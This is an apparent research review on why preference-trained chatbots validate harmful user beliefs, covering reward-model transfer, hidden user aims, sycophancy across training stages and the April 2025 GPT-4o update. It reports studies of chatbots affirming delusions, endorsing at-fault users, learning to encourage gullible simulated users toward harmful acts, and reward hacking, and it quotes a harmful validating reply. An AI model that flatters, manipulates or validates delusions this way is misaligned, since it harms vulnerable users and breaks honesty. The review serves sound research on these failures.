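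A good correction might score poorly for reasons unrelated to agreement. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a judge that predicts user satisfaction gave lower rewards to replies that urged caution and, in two advice settings, to replies that referred the user to a professional. This judge is not a reward model trained on human comparisons, but if such a model behaved the same way, telling someone to ring their prescriber would lower the correction's score.

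Reward models may also score validating replies highly because of the penalty for hedging reported in *One Bias After Another*. An honest reply to the person who stopped their medication may have to admit that a chatbot cannot know what their family is doing. "Trust your own judgement" doesn't admit this, so it could score higher even if the reward model had not learned to favour agreement.

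## When the danger or the user's aim is hidden from the model

Under the transfer hypothesis, the high scores come from what the reward model has learned about validation. They could also come from information the model lacks, in two ways. First, the model may have learned that validation should score lower in danger, but fail to detect the danger and score the reply as if the message were ordinary. Second, people who send similar messages may want different things, and a model that cannot tell them apart may learn an average of their preferences.

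Suppose the person who stopped their medication writes only, "I've come off my tablets and my family are furious. Was I right to trust my own judgement?" Other people might send the same message after stopping a drug because of its side effects, with their doctor's agreement, and a supportive reply would suit them. A reward model that scores the validating reply higher may have a good rule, but the message leaves out this person's suspicion of a plot. If the validating reply scores lower once the message mentions the plot, missing information was the problem. If the model detects the danger and still scores the validating reply higher, the problem is what it learned, whether through transfer or from raters who preferred validation in such cases.

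Undetected danger overlaps somewhat with transfer. In the two-number example, the gap is a in safe contexts and a + kb in dangerous ones, and k = 0 for a model that does not distinguish them. Safe comparisons then raise both gaps equally, so removing them would lower the dangerous gap, as the transfer hypothesis predicts. But the remedies differ, because when k = 0, extra comparisons from dangerous contexts can only lower a, which makes validation score worse in every context. The remedy for undetected danger is to give the model more information or improve how it uses the information it has.

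Averaging over hidden aims is easier to distinguish from transfer between prompts. The ideal reward model in Shapira and colleagues' theorem cannot transfer anything from one prompt to another, but it would still average over aims, because the people who disagree have sent the same prompt.

### Why comparisons hide how much is at stake

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as information that affects people's feedback but that the reward model does not receive as input. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly improves the replies for most users and badly harms the students who need the money.

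Write u(y, z) for how good reply y is for a person with hidden context z. If everyone picks the reply that is better for them, the probability that y beats y′ is the share of people for whom u(y, z) is greater than u(y′, z), with ties counting half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count:

BC(y) = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′)

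The proof assumes unlimited data and lets the scores take any values, so collecting more comparisons would not change the ranking.

A comparison records which reply someone preferred but not by how much. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who send the short message about tablets gain one unit from validation, relative to correction, and the other five lose 50 units. If they all choose what is best for them, the validating reply wins 95% of comparisons and the reward gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or +2.94. Yet validation makes people 1.55 units worse off on average. Someone with a delusion may also choose the reply that harms them, which would widen the gap.

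Numerical ratings of benefit would avoid this problem, because a model fitted to them by least squares converges on the average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every reply's value. That condition is doubtful here, because the value of "trust your own judgement" varies far more from person to person than the value of a neutral question.

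They also trained reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, separately and together. The reward model's input does not include which instruction a rater followed. The table shows how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
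|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the 25.1% to the hidden instruction. But the instruction is only partly hidden, because the prompts behind the harmlessness comparisons are often obvious attempts to provoke harm. Adding comparisons from ordinary conversations raised the model's preference for harmful replies by 21 points, but transfer between contexts would also produce such an increase. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it tested compliance with harmful requests, not validation.

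One proposed remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each reply. Judging each reply by the low end of its range reduced one version's preference for harmful replies from 32.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. In principle, the same method could penalise a validating reply whose value depends on facts the user's message leaves out.

### Varying the share of users who want validation

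The theory predicts that a model will average over hidden aims, but it does not predict how this would affect a chatbot's replies. The chatbot could stop distinguishing people who are in the wrong from people who are not, or it could still distinguish them but endorse everyone more readily.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RLVER, a published method for training empathetic chatbots. A language model plays a user with one of 500 profiles, and the chatbot never sees the user's aim. The simulated user talks to the chatbot and reports an emotion score, which becomes the reward. In RLVER's standard mix, 24.6% of these users secretly hope the chatbot will tell them they are blameless. The researchers trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% of these validation-seekers, in ten runs in total.

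They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and the community votes on whether the poster was at fault. The community had voted half of these posters at fault. Two language models judged whether each reply endorsed the poster, meaning it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Of 52 warm replies that named a fault, each judge counted only seven as endorsements, so the measure does not simply track warmth.

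Before training, the chatbot endorsed 34% of posters who were at fault. The three training runs without validation-seekers ended with rates of 34% to 36%. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised the rate by 3.1 percentage points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other.

Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Some versions of the posts ended with a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". In the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11.1 points with such a request and 12.7 points without one. The request reduced the rise by an estimated 13% (95% confidence interval −18% to 34%). Even in the untrained model, it lowered endorsement by less than four points.

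The mix of users seems to be the cause, since runs without validation-seekers barely changed however far training moved the chatbot from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole dialogue by another model that had no access to the user's profile. On posts that asked for honesty, runs with 50% and 0% validation-seekers still differed by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 under the emotion score. But the rater had access to the user's reactions, which probably carried some of the hidden preference into the new reward. A Llama model trained with 50% validation-seekers also endorsed more at-fault posters, but so did one Llama run without any.

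During training, the chatbot had little chance to learn which users to challenge. Predicting a user's aim from their opening message gave a balanced accuracy of only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The chatbot also rarely tried a challenging reply, so there were few to reward. Its endorsement of simulated users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%.

### Discrimination and criterion

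Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, separates two reasons why a chatbot might endorse at-fault posters more often. It may be worse at distinguishing them from other posters, or it may endorse everyone more readily. The theory treats the chatbot as if it scored how blameless each poster seems and endorsed everyone above a threshold. The scores form two overlapping bell curves, one for posters who were at fault and one for those who were not. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those centres, and lowering it increases endorsement of both groups.

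Let H be the endorsement rate for posters who were not at fault and F the rate for those who were. With z as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, the untrained chatbot's rates of 0.61 and 0.34 give

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (0.28 − 0.41) = 0.07

If c falls by 0.46 and d′ stays at 0.69, the chatbot endorses 77% of posters who are not at fault and 52% of those who are, but it still separates the two groups as well as before. If the rate for at-fault posters rose to 52% while the other rate stayed at 61%, d′ would drop to 0.23.

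Zhang and colleagues estimated that the chatbot's threshold fell by 0.46 under one judge and 0.69 under the other when the share of validation-seekers rose from 0% to 50%. Discrimination, the chatbot's ability to tell the cases apart, did not decline under either judge. It may have improved slightly, by 0.12 and 0.06, although the second figure is within the range of chance.

Something similar could happen in a reward model. In the two-number example, suppose a rises from 0.4 to 1.2 while kb stays at −1. The dangerous gap goes from −0.6 to +0.2, so the model now favours validation in danger, although its safe and dangerous gaps still differ by one point. A model can therefore favour harmful validation while still distinguishing the two contexts, and a developer who tests only for that distinction would miss the change.

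The experiment tests the transfer hypothesis only indirectly. The reward came from a simulated user's reaction or a rating of the dialogue, not from a reward model trained on comparisons. Validation also spread from users who wanted it to users who did not, whereas the hypothesis concerns its spread from people who deserve it to people it harms. The users who wanted validation rewarded endorsement even when it was undeserved, so some of the training directly reinforced the error.

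### When the model can see what the user wants

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with the user's aim stated either in the chatbot's instructions or in the user's first message. The chatbot then learned to tailor its endorsements to that aim. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. With other users, it endorsed fewer at-fault posters than it had before training, by 5 to 33 points depending on the run and the judge. Its endorsements tracked fault no better than before, because its answer now depended on the stated aim. There was also a small spillover of about three points to at-fault posters who asked for honesty.

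*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already found targeting in a more dangerous setting. The researchers simulated therapy-like chats with users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on it. The others rewarded proper advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving well with nearly everyone else.

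The two studies used different training algorithms, but their results probably differ because only one chatbot could identify the users who rewarded validation. Within the same setup, training lowered the threshold for everyone when the user's aim was not stated and produced targeting when it was.

The training data for reward models also varies in how much it reveals about the person judging. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its replies, so it can only learn strategies that work on average. In Chatbot Arena, voters judge replies to their own messages, and the wording of a message may reveal what the voter wants to hear. A reward model trained on such votes could learn to score validation most highly for the users who are most eager for it.

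If the model has missed the danger, adding "I think my family is plotting against me" to the medication message should lower the gap, but under targeting it could raise the gap, because the model has learned that people who write such things reward validation.

### Benchmarks and penalties

Standard benchmarks did not detect the lower threshold. The trained Qwen models endorsed at-fault posters more often, by 6 to 25 points, but changes in their scores on ELEPHANT's validation measure ranged from −8.4 to +1.8 points. For these models, the measure counted at least 73% of warm replies that named the poster's fault as validating, the same confusion of warmth with endorsement that Pulipaka and colleagues found. Scores on SycophancyEval, a test based on work by Sharma and colleagues, stayed within about four points of the starting model's. Scores on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence,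 did not vary consistently with the share of validation-seekers.

Williams and colleagues also found no difference on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks when 2% of users rewarded encouragement. They give a different explanation, which is that the harmful behaviour appeared only with certain users and a general benchmark contains few messages that would trigger it.

Adding a penalty for endorsement to the reward did not work reliably. Zhang and colleagues first penalised endorsement for users who wanted reflection or debate, while still hiding those aims from the chatbot. Endorsement fell in one run and rose in another. In a third, it fell in conversations like those used in training but rose by 9.5 points for new posts that asked for honesty. They then penalised endorsement only when the user was at fault. The final version of this penalty eliminated harmful endorsement in one run, reduced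 it in another and failed in the third. Zhang and colleagues did not try the exact penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose, so these failures don't rule it out.

One proposal is to control the chatbot's threshold for giving support directly, for instance by adding simulated users who reward being challenged. This makes sense if the chatbot can still tell when support would be harmful. It would help less with a short message from someone who has stopped taking their tablets, because a higher threshold would also withhold support from people who stopped for good reasons.

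### Undetected danger and unused danger

Even when a message contains the facts that indicate danger, a model may fail to recognise the danger, or may recognise it and reply as if it had not. The strict form of the transfer hypothesis predicts the second failure. A test for this failure must first establish that the model can recognise the danger. Similarly, *One Bias After Another* kept only the questions that each reward model ranked correctly when no user's guess was included.

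In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), simulated users made delusional claims over several turns to Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. The models affirmed claims in conversation that they correctly criticized when Luthra presented the same claims alone, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the affirmations.

Luthra also tried to correct the models during the conversation in three ways: telling the model to be honest, telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident, and asking it to assess itself. The models pushed back explicitly each time, but went back to affirming the claims within a few turns once the user resumed the original line. Luthra's tentative, untested explanation is that a model's own earlier validating replies outweigh a brief correction. The samples were small, and most of the interventions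 used only Haiku 5.5.

The isolated test shows that a model can recognise a delusion when asked directly about the claim, but not whether it does so unasked during a friendly conversation. An affirming reply in such a conversation could mean that the model never assessed the claim or that its assessment had no effect on the reply.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating these failures with a larger experiment. They simulated 4,200 conversations between six chat models and users whose distress grew until they disclosed thoughts of harming themselves or others. They ran each scenario in two matched versions. The user was distressed in both, but in one also held a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot was conscious.

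In some conversations, the model had to assess the user's distress before each reply. During the last four turns, the models rated distress as moderate, the level the scenario called for, in 88% to 99% of turns with a delusion and 94% to 100% of turns without one. Without this step, several models were much less likely to help a deluded user than one who was only distressed. After users disclosed thoughts of harm, OLMo-3-7B directed them to professional or other support at least once in 66% of the distress-only conversations, but in only 22% of those with a delusion. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not show this failure.

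The models differed more in recognising delusions than in recognising distress. When asked whether the user held delusional beliefs, OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, so much of its failure may come from not detecting the danger. Qwen3-30B scored 0.87 on a detection measure where 1 is perfect. Yet when it was not asked that question, it confirmed the delusion to some degree in more than half of its turns. Its failure looks much more like not acting on a danger it can detect.

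The four weaker models confirmed delusions significantly less often when prompted to assess the user's beliefs and then write guidance for their own reply, but not when prompted to assess the user's distress. Writing guidance without an explicit assessment did not make them more likely to direct users to help, so these models seem to need a prompt to treat a delusion as a warning sign.

Transfer could explain why a model doesn't use signs of danger, but so could raters who preferred validation in such conversations, or Luthra's idea that the effects of earlier replies accumulate. Aquilina and colleagues found some support for Luthra's idea. Long runs of replies that accepted the user's premises went with fewer interventions when the user was deluded (a correlation of −0.44) and slightly more when the user was only distressed (+0.26). These correlations come from simulated conversations with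 models that write replies, not reward models. A reward model built on Qwen3-30B might inherit that model's ability to detect delusions, or lose it during preference training. The scenarios also left out persecutory delusions, the kind in the medication case.

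## Other places where harmful validation can begin

A chatbot can endorse a user's delusion even if its reward model scores the endorsement low, or if it never had a reward model. It may have learned to agree with users before preference training. Developers may also accidentally reward agreement through written grading instructions or users' ratings, and giving a trained chatbot a profile of the user can make it more agreeable. None of these explanations requires transfer within a reward model.

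### Sycophancy before preference training

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. A base model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate example replies to instructions. Preference training comes next, and some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of small open models. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues for a wrong one. An older test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, where 50% would be neutral. The ELEPHANT score averages four measures of social sycophancy. All figures are percentages.

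| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
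| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the model's score at the end of SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points on opinions for OLMo 3, came from the reinforcement learning that followed preference training.

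This is good evidence that a model can become sycophantic without any preference training of its own. But human preferences may still have influenced the small models indirectly, because much of the SFT data consists of replies written by leading commercial models that had already gone through preference training. If training with a reward model made one of those models validate too freely, the small models could have learned to do the same from its replies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence.

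The ELEPHANT rows are also easy to misread, because two of the four measures averaged in them are versions of the validation measure, which mostly tracks warmth. Much of the increase during SFT could therefore be friendliness. The framing measure, which is closer to endorsement, was already high in the base models and changed little in most of them.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates answers agreeing with a user's opinion from answers that disagree, then measured how strongly each dataset activates it. The four highest-scoring datasets in every model family came from SFT, which used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. However, preferred replies scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data also favoured whatever the direction represents.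 The direction may partly represent tone, since the top datasets contain many words like "glad" and "fun".

All three families were trained with DPO or a similar method, without a separate reward model. The results are therefore evidence about where a policy's sycophancy comes from, but they cannot show how a reward model would have scored the same replies.

### Why studies of the stages disagree

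Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised OLMo 3's score on SycEval by only 3.3 points, while Blank and colleagues found that it raised the rate at which the model gave way by 20 points. Both found a small fall for Tülu 3. The two OLMo 3 tests used different kinds of pushback. In SycEval, the user argues for a particular wrong answer, sometimes with invented evidence. Blank and colleagues used short challenges such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake".

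Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show why this difference matters. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how firmly the model held its own answer against the one the user suggested:

lead = ln[P(own answer) / P(suggested answer)]

The push is how much the user's suggestion reduces the lead of the model's original answer over the suggested one. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and the push is 1.5, so it can switch. After training, the lead is 3 and the push is 2.5, so the model keeps its answer. A test that counts changed answers would rate the trained model as less sycophantic, although the user now influences it more.

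Yao and colleagues found that deferring to a claim in the user's first message begins in pretraining. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. Dropping an answer after the user objects mostly begins after pretraining. When the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answers. Every later checkpoint dropped its answers more often than its base model did, even when the answers were held equally firmly.

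The medication message resembles the first case, because the person states their belief before the chatbot replies. If they argue with a correction, the second tendency matters too. These tests cover factual knowledge, though, so a model that defers to a professor about chemistry may not defer to a frightened stranger about a plot.

Blank and colleagues also tested whether imitation alone could explain the rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy. They fine-tuned the SFT model on only the preferred replies from the comparisons, and this raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that contrast preferred with rejected replies raised it at least as much as DPO. Earlier training and imitation therefore leave a large part of the rise in this model unexplained.

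### What reward models inherit

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has been through some of these stages, so it could inherit a tendency to favour agreement before it learns from any comparison. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) provides direct evidence that reward models inherit other values this way.

Researchers used ten leading reward models to score every one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher than those built on Meta's Llama models did, while the Llama-based ones gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the underlying language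 models, including versions that had only been pretrained.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from one Llama model and one Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The difference narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through a run on 77,000 comparisons. It largely disappeared only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

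The finding that comparisons can leave an inherited preference in place matters for rare contexts. In the two-number example, where a is the general weight on validation, a reward model might start with a positive a. Ordinary comparisons would correct that weight only if raters disliked validation in general, and there may be too few dangerous comparisons to teach the exception. The model would then score harmful validation highly without having learned to do so from the safe comparisons. However, nobody in this work measured validation, and the finding comes from one-word answers about values, which are very different from a reply to someone in danger.

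As discussed earlier, Yang, Ding and colleagues made reward models more accurate on new kinds of comparison by keeping them able to write text during training. But a method that preserves a model's knowledge of danger may also preserve its inherited biases. Christian and colleagues examined Llama and Gemma reward models trained this way and still found a large difference in values after more than 630,000 comparisons, though they did not isolate the cause.

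### When the policy generalises too far

A policy can spread validation to dangerous contexts even when the reward model scores both contexts correctly. Suppose the reward gap is +0.41 in safe contexts and −1.39 in dangerous ones, and 90% of the training prompts are safe. If the policy cannot tell the contexts apart, it has to validate equally often in both, and the average reward it gains by validating is

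0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 1.39 = +0.23

With β at 0.1, the best policy that cannot tell dangerous contexts from others multiplies its odds of validating by about 10 in every context. A policy that could tell them apart would divide those odds by about a million in dangerous contexts. Real policies fall between these extremes. The chatbot's replies alone would not reveal whether the reward model was at fault, but the negative reward gap in dangerous contexts would show that it was not.

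Experiments on warmth show that a policy can generalise from a friendly style to agreement without any reward model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then used SFT to train five chat models on the rewritten replies.

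The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on plain questions and 11 points higher when the user suggested a wrong answer. The gap was widest, at 12.1 points, when the user also expressed an emotion. The comparable gap without a suggested answer or an emotion was 6.8 points, so more than half of the 12.1 points could reflect a general loss of accuracy rather than a greater readiness to agree.

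As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the warm models' additional errors. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Instructing the original models to be warm, without further training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

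The researchers suggest two possible causes. People often soften or withhold the truth to be kind, so a model may learn from human text that warmth and agreement go together. Or human raters may have rewarded warmth over accuracy during the models' earlier preference training, and warmth training may then have strengthened what the models had learned. The experiment doesn't show which cause is responsible, because all five models had already been trained as chat assistants.

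An informal replication used conversations about delusions instead of quiz questions. Its author trained versions of a chat model on warm, cold or unchanged replies, then ran each through scripted conversations with an increasingly erratic user. The warm version went along with the delusions more than the version trained on unchanged replies did, and the cold version less. But there were only nine scripts, and when the author read the conversations, the versions seemed more alike than different.

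Warmth training might lead to harmful validation in two ways. It might bring out a sycophantic character that the model had already learned to imitate, which would affect everything the model writes. Or the effect might arise within each reply, because a model chooses each word based on the words before it. After the model opens with "That took courage", a correction may fit less naturally.

One comparison in the replication seems to favour the second mechanism. Training the model on replies with a compliment added at the front, but otherwise unchanged, had a small effect, while instructing it to compliment the user had a larger one. The rest of each training reply did not depend on the compliment, so the model may have learned to write the rest of its replies as if the compliment weren't there.

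The replication also raised doubts about the original measure. When a user asserted a wrong answer, about as many answers got better as got worse. Some questions in TruthfulQA, one of the original tests, also have debatable answer keys. For instance, one accepted answer to what happens if you open an umbrella indoors is that you might knock something over, but a grader may fail a reply that says some people believe it brings bad luck. The replicator did not have the original code or data, so the discrepancy may come from the replication.

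### Written rubrics that reward agreement

Some developers replace human raters with a language model that follows a written rubric, and the rubric can reward harmful validation directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The rubric for user-centricity favoured treating the user as "the authority on their own situation". A language model that follows either rubric could easily prefer "Trust your own judgement" in the medication case.

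For each of 20 values, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B once with a rubric that stressed the value and once with a rubric that stressed its opposite. The training method, GRPO, samples several replies to each prompt and converts their scores into

(score − average score) / standard deviation

Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, small but consistent differences in score can matter. If two replies score 5.0 and 5.1, they get values of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 2 and 8.

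After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the rubrics that stressed the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test replies, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap grew steadily, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 2.95 at step 1,000. By then it was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately selected values whose rubrics were likely to reward agreement. When they tried 20 random values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. Comparing the selected rubrics with their opposites also makes the effect look larger than it would against ordinary training. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time. The selected rubrics raised that rate by about two percentage points, and the opposite rubrics lowered it by about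 one. The experiment is strong evidence that a badly worded rubric can cause harm by itself, but it doesn't measure how often developers write one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of harmful validation in a released chatbot closely matches the medication example. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), one user told the updated model that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

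In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that its update had gone wrong because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, these changes had reduced the effect of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

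A developer could also cause harmful validation by combining a new signal badly with the main reward model, even if that model's own scores stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the medication case the main signal scores the correction 1.4 points above the validating reply, while the thumbs signal scores the validating reply 2 points above the correction. If OpenAI had counted the thumbs signal at half weight, the correction would still have won by 0.4 points, but at full weight the validating reply would have won by 0.6.

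OpenAI did not explain why the thumbs signal would favour validation, saying only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Users with delusions may have given a thumbs-up to replies that endorsed their delusions, which would be a problem with the ratings. Or most ratings may have come from people who deserved support, and a model trained on those ratings may have learned to validate users too widely, as the transfer hypothesis predicts.

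Some possible causes did not involve ratings. Georgetown Law quotes OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin as saying that the update launched with a system message, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, that had unintended effects. OpenAI also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. On 27 April, before withdrawing the update, the company changed the system message to reduce much of the harm. This suggests that instructions could restrain the behaviour, but not that they had caused it.

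Georgetown Law describes the episode as reward hacking. That is plausible, but OpenAI's accounts also fit biased ratings, transfer, poor weighting or a combination of these. To distinguish between these explanations, OpenAI would have to retrain the update with one change removed at a time. If OpenAI was right that its main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, the episode is some evidence against transfer in that signal, but not in the signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

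OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. They included no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

### User profiles

A chatbot can become more sycophantic after training if it receives information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions designed to invite agreement, each written for a particular invented user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Across the models, the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding a different user's profile made little difference.

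Conversation history had a smaller effect. A long conversation that revealed a person's character and views raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the conversation was with a different person. A conversation of the same length about science, mathematics and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. When that technical conversation came between the right profile and the question, inappropriate agreement was only 2.42 points higher than with the question alone.

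This effect cannot come from a reward model scoring replies during the conversation, because a reward model normally plays no part once the chatbot is in use. The chatbot must have become sensitive to profiles during training. It may have learned from human text to suit its replies to its audience, or from preference training that people reward replies that match their views. The experiment compares finished models, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

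The profiles were also synthetic and expressed people's preferences more plainly than real data usually would, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. In a secondary comparison, the models became more agreeable by almost the same amount on medium-stakes and high-stakes questions (6.94 and 6.99 points).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers might summarise profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for correction. Leaving the profile out could backfire in the medication case. If the person has had a psychotic episode before, the profile may be the only record of it, and a chatbot without the profile would have less reason to suspect they are in danger.

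## Experiments that would separate the explanations

A positive reward gap in the medication case could come from the safe comparisons, raters' choices in dangerous cases, or the starting language model. To find the cause, researchers have to vary one part of the training and check whether the gap changes.

For the transfer hypothesis, that part is the labels on the safe comparisons. Write G(s, d) for the average reward gap over a set of dangerous test prompts, for a model trained with safe labels s and dangerous labels d. The transfer effect is

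T = G(s₁, d) − G(s₀, d)

where validation wins more of the safe comparisons under s₁ than under s₀, and nothing else differs. The hypothesis is that T is above zero. A gap of +0.8 under both sets of labels would be harmful, but it would count against transfer.

A reply's raw scores can't be meaningfully compared across two prompts, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, as *From Approximation to Emergence* also shows. They can't be compared across two reward models either, since each training run can produce different constants. Subtracting the correcting reply's score from the validating reply's score, within the same prompt and model, removes the constant.

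Subtraction doesn't remove differences in scale, which can be large. For *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, researchers further trained a leading reward model to prefer the politer of two sound medical replies, then scored 799 pairs of harmful and sound advice. The average lead of the sound advice shrank from 37.06 points to 2.98. Most of this change came from the model's scores moving closer together, and the model still scored the sound reply higher in 90.5% of pairs, so the 34-point drop overstates any shift toward harmful advice. Researchers should therefore compare models that have had the same amount of training with each other, not with the starting checkpoint. They should also report the share of prompts with a positive gap, which does not depend on scale.

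### The main experiment

No published study appears to have measured T for validating replies. An experiment that did so could run as follows.

1. Collect 20,000 safe prompts and 2,000 dangerous ones, and have one language model write a validating and a correcting reply to each.
2. Label the safe comparisons in three ways, so that validation wins 20%, 50% or 80% of them. The prompts and replies stay the same.
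3. Label the dangerous comparisons so that correction nearly always wins, or so that validation does. In a third version, replace them with the same number of comparisons about something unrelated, such as cooking.
4. Train a reward model on each of the nine combinations, always from the same checkpoint and with the same settings. Repeat with at least five random seeds, which makes 45 models.
5. Measure the gap on kinds of danger that no training comparison covered.

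The starting checkpoint should be a language model with no preference training, because an existing reward model might already contain the effect under study. The reward model in the politeness experiment, for example, had learned from 26 million comparisons.

One model should write both replies, because Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3's sycophancy depended on which models had written the preferred and rejected replies. Filtering out the 60,000 comparisons that a detection method ranked as most responsible did not reduce the sycophancy. But a model that writes both replies in one go may exaggerate the contrast between them. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* avoided this by generating the harmful and sound replies in separate passes. It also used DeepSeek V4 Pro for the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 for the test pairs, so that a reward model could not do well merely by recognising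 one writer's style.

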